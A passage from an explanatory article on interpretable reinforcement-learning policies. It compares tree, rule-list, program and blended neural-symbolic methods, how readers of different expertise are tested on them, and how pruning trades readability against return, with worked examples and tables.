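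Effort can lower a format's ratings even if it helps the reader. In the city study, trees took longest to consider and were the least popular format, but people using them made the fewest repeated mistakes. The study doesn't show that the extra time reduced those mistakes. If the extra time did help, people completing a questionnaire straight after the task would be marking trees down for useful effort.

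### Novices and experts

What a reader gains from a policy may depend on their expertise in the task, which is different from experience with the notation. Michel–Delétie and Sarker report that explanations can help novices work with an AI system but don't necessarily help experts. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a study in which more explainable methods may have disrupted neurologists' decisions.

A description of a policy may not help an expert, for at least two reasons. She may already be able to predict what a sensible agent will do, so the description adds little and takes time to read. A tree that tests things in an unfamiliar order could also interfere with her own way of dividing up the problem. She may therefore do better without a tree on the screen when she is helping an agent to complete a task, but she still needs to read the tree when her job is to approve the policy or find its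 faults.

It is therefore a mistake to call a policy suitable for "experts" without saying what they are experts in. For the highway policy, a driving instructor and a programmer could both count as experts. The instructor would be more likely to notice an unsafe overtaking rule, and the programmer would probably find the if-else statements easier to follow.

### Using ratings and predictions together

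The simplest precaution is to recruit the people who will read the policy. Online workers can reasonably stand in for the general public, but not for railway controllers or certification engineers. The city study used mostly university students, with an average age of about 24 in each experiment. All of these experiments come from overlapping teams that include Gombolay. A replication by other researchers, with professional readers, would add more than another large sample of students.

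The results should also appear separately for each group of readers, because the average depends on who happened to take part. Suppose a prediction test gives these invented results:

| Readers | Correct with the tree | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 90% | 60% |
| Other readers | 55% | 65% |

If half of the participants are programmers, the tree scores higher than text, 72.5% to 62.5%. If only a fifth are programmers, text scores higher, 64% to 62%. A company could not tell from either average which format to give its drivers. Each group also has to be large enough to analyse. The 46 experienced participants in the highway study were split across four formats, so each format had 11 or 12 of them if the split was even.

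Researchers should collect ratings and predictions separately, and decide in advance which will determine the choice of format. Otherwise they can pick whichever measure favours their own method. For a policy that could injure someone, researchers could reasonably set a minimum prediction accuracy for every group of readers, including on rare states and states near a boundary, and use ratings only to choose among the formats that reach it. If no format does, the policy needs to be simpler or the readers need training.

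Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may not use what they dislike. Tambwekar and Gombolay note that ratings based on the Technology Acceptance Model correlate strongly with whether people adopt a technology. A driver can switch off a display she finds confusing, even if it would help her predict the car's behavior well. The participant who relied on the video gained nothing from the text. Ratings matter less for an auditor, who has to read the policy whether or not she likes the format.

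Comments can also show what to improve. One participant complained that the simplified text had separate sentences for left and right that could have been combined. The designers could fix that and then check whether both predictions and ratings improve. They should also repeat the questionnaire after several days of use, since Tambwekar and Gombolay point out that people who dislike a format at first may come to prefer it with practice.

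Different readers can use different formats. A program can generate both text and a tree from the same policy, so a newcomer could start with the text and turn to the tree to predict an action. Both versions must change whenever the policy does, and the prediction test should use the version readers will have at work.

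## Weighing traceability against scalability when choosing symbolic components

A better format helps readers only with the symbolic part of an agent. Many designs leave some of the work to a neural network because networks handle images and large state spaces better. This makes the agent more scalable, but a reader tracing an action back to its causes may reach the network and find no more explicit steps to follow.

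| Design | Where the trace of an action ends | What limits its growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or rules found by search | At the measured inputs | Search time |
| Tree or rules trained with a neural critic | At the measured inputs | Unstable training, number of rules |
| Distilled tree that replaces the network | At the measured inputs | Size needed to imitate the network |
| Distilled tree that describes a network still in control | At the tree, which may disagree with the network | Size, and the number of disagreements |
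| Neural perception under symbolic rules | At the features the network computes | Whether those features mean anything |
| Blend of a neural and a symbolic policy | At the weight given to the neural policy | How often the network decides |

### Searching for a tree or rule list

The most thorough way to find a small tree is to try every possible one. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents a program that does this for a fixed list of thresholds and starting states. With P possible tests and A actions, there are up to Pⁿ × Aⁿ⁺¹ trees of a given shape with n tests. Four state variables with ten thresholds each and two actions therefore allow up to about a million trees of a given shape with three tests, and 524 billion with six.

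The program can skip many of these trees without missing the best one. Suppose it has just run a tree that tests whether a variable is at least 1, and the lowest value that passed the test was 2.3. A threshold of 2 would have led to the same actions, so the program goes straight to 3. On MountainCar, with depth-two trees and a single starting state, this cut the number of trees it ran from 518,000 to 20,000 and the time from 4.72 seconds to 0.21.

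The search guarantees that no other tree with the same thresholds and size limit reaches the goal in fewer steps from the chosen starting states. If no such tree can reach the goal, the search proves that too. But the environment has to be deterministic, and the search time grows exponentially. For trees of depth three, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per variable raised the average time on MountainCar from 6 seconds to 446. Demirović and colleagues acknowledge that large trees and environments with many dimensions may be too hard for the method.

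Evolutionary search is more flexible but gives no guarantee. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) starts with 200 random rule lists and runs each for five episodes. A list's score is its average return minus a penalty for every condition it contains. An archive keeps the best list for each combination of length and average threshold, so short lists can survive even when longer ones score higher. The method then swaps rules between the best lists and mutates them.

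On MountainCar, this produced a list with five rules and seven conditions, where p is the position and v the velocity:

1. If v is above 0, push right.
2. Otherwise, if p is between 0.30 and 0.60 and v is above −0.07, push left.
3. Otherwise, if p is above 0.30, push right.
4. Otherwise, if p is below 0.60, push left.
5. Otherwise, if v is above −0.03, push right.
6. Otherwise, push left.

Most of this list has no effect. The episode ends at position 0.5, so the fourth rule applies to every state the first three don't cover, and the fifth is never used. The third applies only if the car is moving left at exactly the speed limit of 0.07, which it can't reach so close to the top of the hill. The list therefore uses seven conditions to express "push right if the car is moving right, otherwise push left", which needs only one. The list for Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part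 pendulum, could also be shorter, because it repeats a condition and its last rule has the same action as the default. Removing both would leave four conditions instead of seven. A penalty on length evidently doesn't guarantee a short policy, and a designer should remove redundant rules before counting conditions.

Shahnazari and colleagues report an average return of −88.7 for the MountainCar list and −108.2 for a neural network. But the network's figure seems to come from the point where it passed the success threshold of −110, and the network that Ringer and Tokic used scored −101 on the same task. Each list was also tested on only five episodes, so the best list in a large population may have scored well partly because of easy starting positions.

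Even a short rule can be misread. The CartPole policy pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30. Shahnazari and colleagues say the policy acts when the angular velocity is positive, but the condition also holds when the pole is turning slowly the other way.

### Training a tree with a neural critic

Neural networks learn by gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the result. A small change to a tree's threshold usually changes no action, so there is no gradient to follow. SYMPOL, the method that produced the DistShift tree, gets around this by using ordinary yes-or-no tests when the agent acts but calculating updates as if each test were gradual.

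Marton and colleagues combine the tree with a neural network called a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. Training uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The finished agent doesn't need the critic, so a reader can trace every action to the inputs. The reasons training produced a particular threshold can't be traced, but few readers need to know them.

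In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) pair a neural critic with an ensemble of rules. They report that the combination matches or exceeds representative methods in seven environments. A reader can trace an ensemble's action to the rules that contributed to it, but whether she could predict the action depends on the number of rules.

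To counter the instability of training a tree, SYMPOL collects increasing amounts of experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. Marton also tried SYMPOL with A2C, a less stable learning algorithm. It still did better than the other readable policies, and in the continuous version of MountainCar it was the only method with a positive return, neural networks included. Since networks solve this task with other algorithms, the result probably has more to do with A2C than with trees. Marton also suspects that instability is the cause, but notes that confirming this would take more experiments.

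### What distillation loses

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees of limited depth distilled from a network. The table gives the average returns.

| Environment | Network | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
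| LunarLander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |

SYMPOL's directly trained trees averaged about 50 nodes across all the environments tested, compared with 60 and 292 for two sets of distilled trees. Direct training clearly did better on Pendulum, where a small tree can't copy the network closely, but distillation lost no performance on MountainCar.

None of the trees in the table can land the craft in LunarLander. However, Ringer and Tokic pruned a distilled tree for the continuous version to 32 leaves, and it still had an average return of 206.4. The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions have different actions and the distillation method Ringer and Tokic adopted can use oblique tests. Still, the result suggests that fairly small trees can land the craft and that the methods in the table failed to find one.

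### Fidelity and return

Fidelity matters most for a distilled tree that only describes a network. For one that replaces the network, what matters is its own return.

The two measures can rank policies differently. In the earlier LunarLander example from *ReShap*, the tree had the higher fidelity, but logistic regression earned over four times as much reward. The tree is therefore the better choice for describing the network, and logistic regression for replacing it.

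The tree agreed with the network in 78% of states. If agreement were independent from one state to the next, the two would choose the same ten actions in a row only about 8% of the time. Disagreements probably cluster, which would allow longer stretches of agreement, but an investigator still couldn't rely on the tree to explain a whole landing. She should run both policies on the recorded states and discard the tree's explanation wherever the actions differ. Even where they match, the network may have used different features to choose the action.

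Percentages of a network's return can also hide poor performance. Logistic regression earned 198.4% of this network's return and the tree 45.6%. If the network had earned a hypothetical 50 points, they would have earned about 99 and 23, both far below 200, the usual threshold for solving LunarLander. A report should give the returns themselves.

The linear regression in *ReShap* shows even more clearly the risk of judging a replacement by its form. Its formula is short and uses named physical quantities, but it treats action labels as amounts. It computes one number and rounds it to the nearest label, where 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a result halfway between "left" and "right" fires the main engine. For the three networks tested, the regression's return ranged from −258% to −1,471% of the original network's return.

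### Networks beneath and beside the rules

A neural perception layer lets symbolic rules work on images, as in the *ReShap* trees with numbered features discussed earlier. In RoadRunner, an Atari game with 18 actions, those trees achieved 98.9% and 102.7% of the returns of two different networks, and in MsPacman they matched the original returns almost exactly. But their actions can be traced only to features whose meaning nobody knows.

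BlendRL, a method by Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, gives the network a share of the decisions instead. It runs a neural policy on the image and a logical policy on a list of objects, and combines their action probabilities:

π = β × π(neural) + (1 − β) × π(logic).

Readable rules can set β, the weight between 0 and 1 that balances the network against the logical policy. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders and fights off monkeys, the network gets more weight when a monkey or a coconut is close, and the logical policy gets more when nothing is around. Its rules then guide the player's route, for example by moving right if the ladder is to the right on the same floor.

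Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monkey is near and β is 0.8. The network gives "punch" a probability of 70% and "up" 10%, while the logical policy gives "up" 90% and "punch" 0%. The blend gives "punch" 0.8 × 70% = 56% and "up" 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. The reader can see that the action probably came from the network, and that the network got most of the weight because a monkey was near, but not why the network favored "punch". In this game, the reader therefore can't fully trace decisions at the most dangerous moments, which an auditor would most want to examine.

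The method does scale better than purely logical policies. In the table, 100 corresponds to human performance.

| Game | Better of two neural networks | NUDGE (logic only) | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98.4 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 61.3 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 28.4 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

Shindo and colleagues also replaced the logical reasoner with one that needs less memory. They say NUDGE's memory use grows with the square of the number of objects and relations, while BlendRL's grows linearly. BlendRL also differs from NUDGE in that a language model wrote its rules, its predicates and the code that evaluates them, so the blend may not account for the whole improvement. Someone also has to test the predicates, since no expert defined them.

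A report on a blended policy should include how often the network has most of the weight. If that is 5% of steps, the readable rules describe most of the agent's behaviour. If it is 60%, they mainly describe what happens between the important decisions. Shindo and colleagues mention that β can also work as a switch, giving full control to whichever policy has more weight. This would at least show which policy chose each action.

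### Does readability cost performance?

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past strokes, most methods reach similar accuracy. Many models may then be about equally good, which makes it more likely that at least one is simple. A readable model also makes errors in the data easier to find, and fixing them improves accuracy. Their main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. It can require more than 130 variables, but doesn't seem to be more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses only a few.

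They concede that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly for extremely small models, and that finding an interpretable model can be computationally hard. Both points matter for policies. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods* (2018) cites a proof by Petrik and Luss that computing an optimal interpretable policy is NP-hard. The exponential search times that Demirović and colleagues measured show the same difficulty in practice.

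When a readable policy does worse than a network, either no readable policy of that size does well or the search failed to find one. The search seems to have failed on LunarLander, since the pruned tree with 32 leaves does well there. For the running robots discussed earlier, it may be that no tree of that size with fixed actions in its leaves does well, but nobody has searched all such trees to check.

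Rudin and colleagues are therefore right that one shouldn't assume a loss of performance in advance. But their evidence comes mostly from prediction tasks, where one mistake doesn't lead to another, and a project with a deadline can't use a good readable policy that nobody can find in time. In practice, a project has to judge how much performance it would lose by using a readable policy it can find with the methods and computing time available, and that loss differs from task to task.

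### Capping a program's depth

One way to keep a policy readable is to limit its size before the search begins. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) does this with ProRL, a system for job-shop scheduling, where the steps of many jobs must be assigned to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. ProRL's programs choose which of five established dispatching rules, such as "shortest step first", to apply next, rather than choosing a step directly.

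The conditions are weighted sums of five quantities: the balance of machine loads (LD), the share of machines available (AM), the share of steps available (AO), the balance of remaining job times (JD) and the balance of the shortest remaining step times (ST). One learned program is:

- If 1.00 + 0.79LD − 0.84AM + 1.20AO − 0.84JD − 1.84ST is above 0, favour the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24LD + 1.66AM + 1.35AO − 1.98JD + 1.46ST is above 0, favour the job with the fewest steps remaining.
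- Otherwise, take the shortest step.

Suppose all five quantities are 0.5. The first sum is then 0.235, so the job with the most work remaining goes first. If ST rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133 and the second is 0.307, so the job with the fewest steps remaining goes first. A planner can work out these sums with a calculator and then apply a dispatching rule that many factories already use.

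ProRL changes the program's structure at random, tunes the weights of each new version separately and keeps the best result. Hu and colleagues limit the depth to 4, following earlier work on learned programs, because people find large programs hard to understand. They prove that the bound on the loss compared with the best policy shrinks by a constant factor with each extra level, provided every condition reduces the remaining region of states by at least that factor. If the factor is one half, an extra level halves the bound but can double the program's length.

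A depth limit helps an operator more than an auditor. If depth 4 allows four conditions on a path, an operator never has to compute more than four sums. But a full program could contain 15 conditions with six numbers each, so an auditor would have to study 90 numbers instead of the 12 in the example.

The next table shows how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones.

| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
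|---|---|---|
| Best single dispatching rule for each problem | 17.71% | 7.74% |
| Neural network that chooses among the five rules | 16.96% | 7.06% |
| ProRL | 9.14% | 1.02% |
| Neural network that samples whole schedules | 6.50% | 2.10% |
| Conventional solver with one hour | 0.02% | 3.90% |

When both chose from the same five dispatching rules, ProRL's readable program did much better than the network. Hu and colleagues think this is because the reward arrives only when the schedule is complete, which makes it hard for a network to evaluate individual decisions. On the smaller problems, though, the network that builds whole schedules did better than ProRL. Part of the performance lost to readability may therefore come from the restriction to familiar dispatching rules, not from the program that selects them.

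ProRL also trains separately for each scheduling problem. With a budget of 100 episodes, training takes less than a minute on average and already produces better schedules than any single rule. But training on a new problem can produce a new program, which anyone who approves the programs would then have to read.

### Pruning a tree and checking its return

Ringer and Tokic shrink the tree after learning. Their usage-based method removes rarely visited nodes in batches and reruns the tree after each removal. It accepts and records an edit only if the return is high enough. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

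The return that counts as high enough depends on the last accepted tree:

R(min) = min(max(R(previous) − Δ, Φ), Γ).

Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original return minus Δ. The Γ term prevents one lucky run from making the next requirement too strict.

With an original return of 236.5, an invented tolerance of 5% per step and a floor at 60% of the original, Δ is 11.8, Φ is 141.9 and Γ is 224.7. If the last accepted tree earned 200, the next one must earn at least 188.2. Small losses can add up under this rule, so the return could fall from 236.5 to the floor of 141.9 in eight steps with every tree passing its checks.

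These are some of the results for LunarLanderContinuous:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 117 | 149.0 | 162.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

As the tree shrinks, the return drops to 149.0 at 117 leaves, then recovers to 206.4 at 32. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can sometimes improve a policy by removing branches that fit the training data too closely, but chance may explain part of the pattern. If each average came from 20 episodes, the 38-point drop between 32 and 31 leaves would be smaller than its standard error of about 41. With 100 episodes, the standard error would be about 18, and the drop would be harder to attribute to chance.

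Choosing the 32-leaf tree because its return stands out from its neighbours' also risks selecting a lucky measurement, so its return should be measured again on fresh episodes before anyone relies on it. The large standard deviations also matter, because a craft that lands well in most episodes and crashes in the rest can have the same average return as one that always lands clumsily. A report should therefore include the share of episodes that end in a crash.

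Averages can also hide the loss of a safety rule. Suppose a branch prevents a crash that would lose the agent 200 points, but the agent needs it in only one episode out of 100. Removing the branch lowers the average return by two points, well within the tolerance of 11.8. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are essential, so they check the return, but this check will miss a node whose effect is this rare. The designer should mark such branches as protected or test them separately in the states they are meant to handle.

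An auditor can use the record of accepted edits to see which branches disappeared and what happened to the return. Ringer and Tokic regard this record as part of the policy's interpretability. It helps explain why a branch is missing, but an auditor still has to understand the remaining tree. Ringer and Tokic leave tests with users to future work.

### Choosing for an auditor and an operator

Suppose a team uses the pruning figures to choose one of these trees for a simulator that pauses before each action. Before comparing the trees, the team decides on the reader, the task, and the minimum acceptable return and prediction accuracy.

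The minimum return is 200 for both readers. The operator has the tree in front of her and 30 seconds to work out the next action, and she must be right at least 90% of the time. The auditor has a day to predict what the tree does across whole regions of states, for example whether the main engine can stay off while the craft is falling fast near the ground, and at least 80% of her answers must be correct.

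Ringer and Tokic measured the returns in the table. The path lengths assume balanced trees, and both columns of accuracy figures are invented.

| Leaves | Average return | Longest path | Operator's accuracy (invented) | Auditor's accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 10 tests | 92% | 25% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 10 tests | 92% | 35% |
| 117 | 149.0 | 7 tests | 95% | 60% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 5 tests | 97% | 85% |
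| 29 | 185.3 | 5 tests | 97% | 86% |

The trees with 117 and 29 leaves have too low a return, whoever the reader is. The other three all meet the operator's minimum accuracy because she follows only one path at a time, so the team can give her the one with the highest return, which has 1,024 leaves. Only the 32-leaf tree suits the auditor, who can't approve either of the larger trees because she can't predict what they do. Choosing it lowers the return by 30 points, or about 13%.

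The operator's options depend on her time limit. If she had only ten seconds and her accuracy with ten tests fell to 80%, the 32-leaf tree would be her only choice too. It is also the only policy that works if the two readers have to share one.

The minimum return needs a margin for error too. If the 32-leaf tree's average and standard deviation stayed the same, the team would need about 550 new episodes to show with 95% confidence that its true average is above 200. For the 1,024-leaf tree, about 19 would be enough. If the smaller tree averaged below 200 in the retest, the auditor would have no acceptable candidate. The team could then prune again from a different starting tree, try another method or openly accept a lower return. It shouldn't lower the accuracy requirement just so that a larger tree passes.

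The same procedure works for mixed designs if the task includes tracing the decision. If a blended policy switches to the network whenever the craft is close to the ground, the auditor can't answer her question about the main engine from the rules. The policy then fails her test, even if it easily meets the minimum return.
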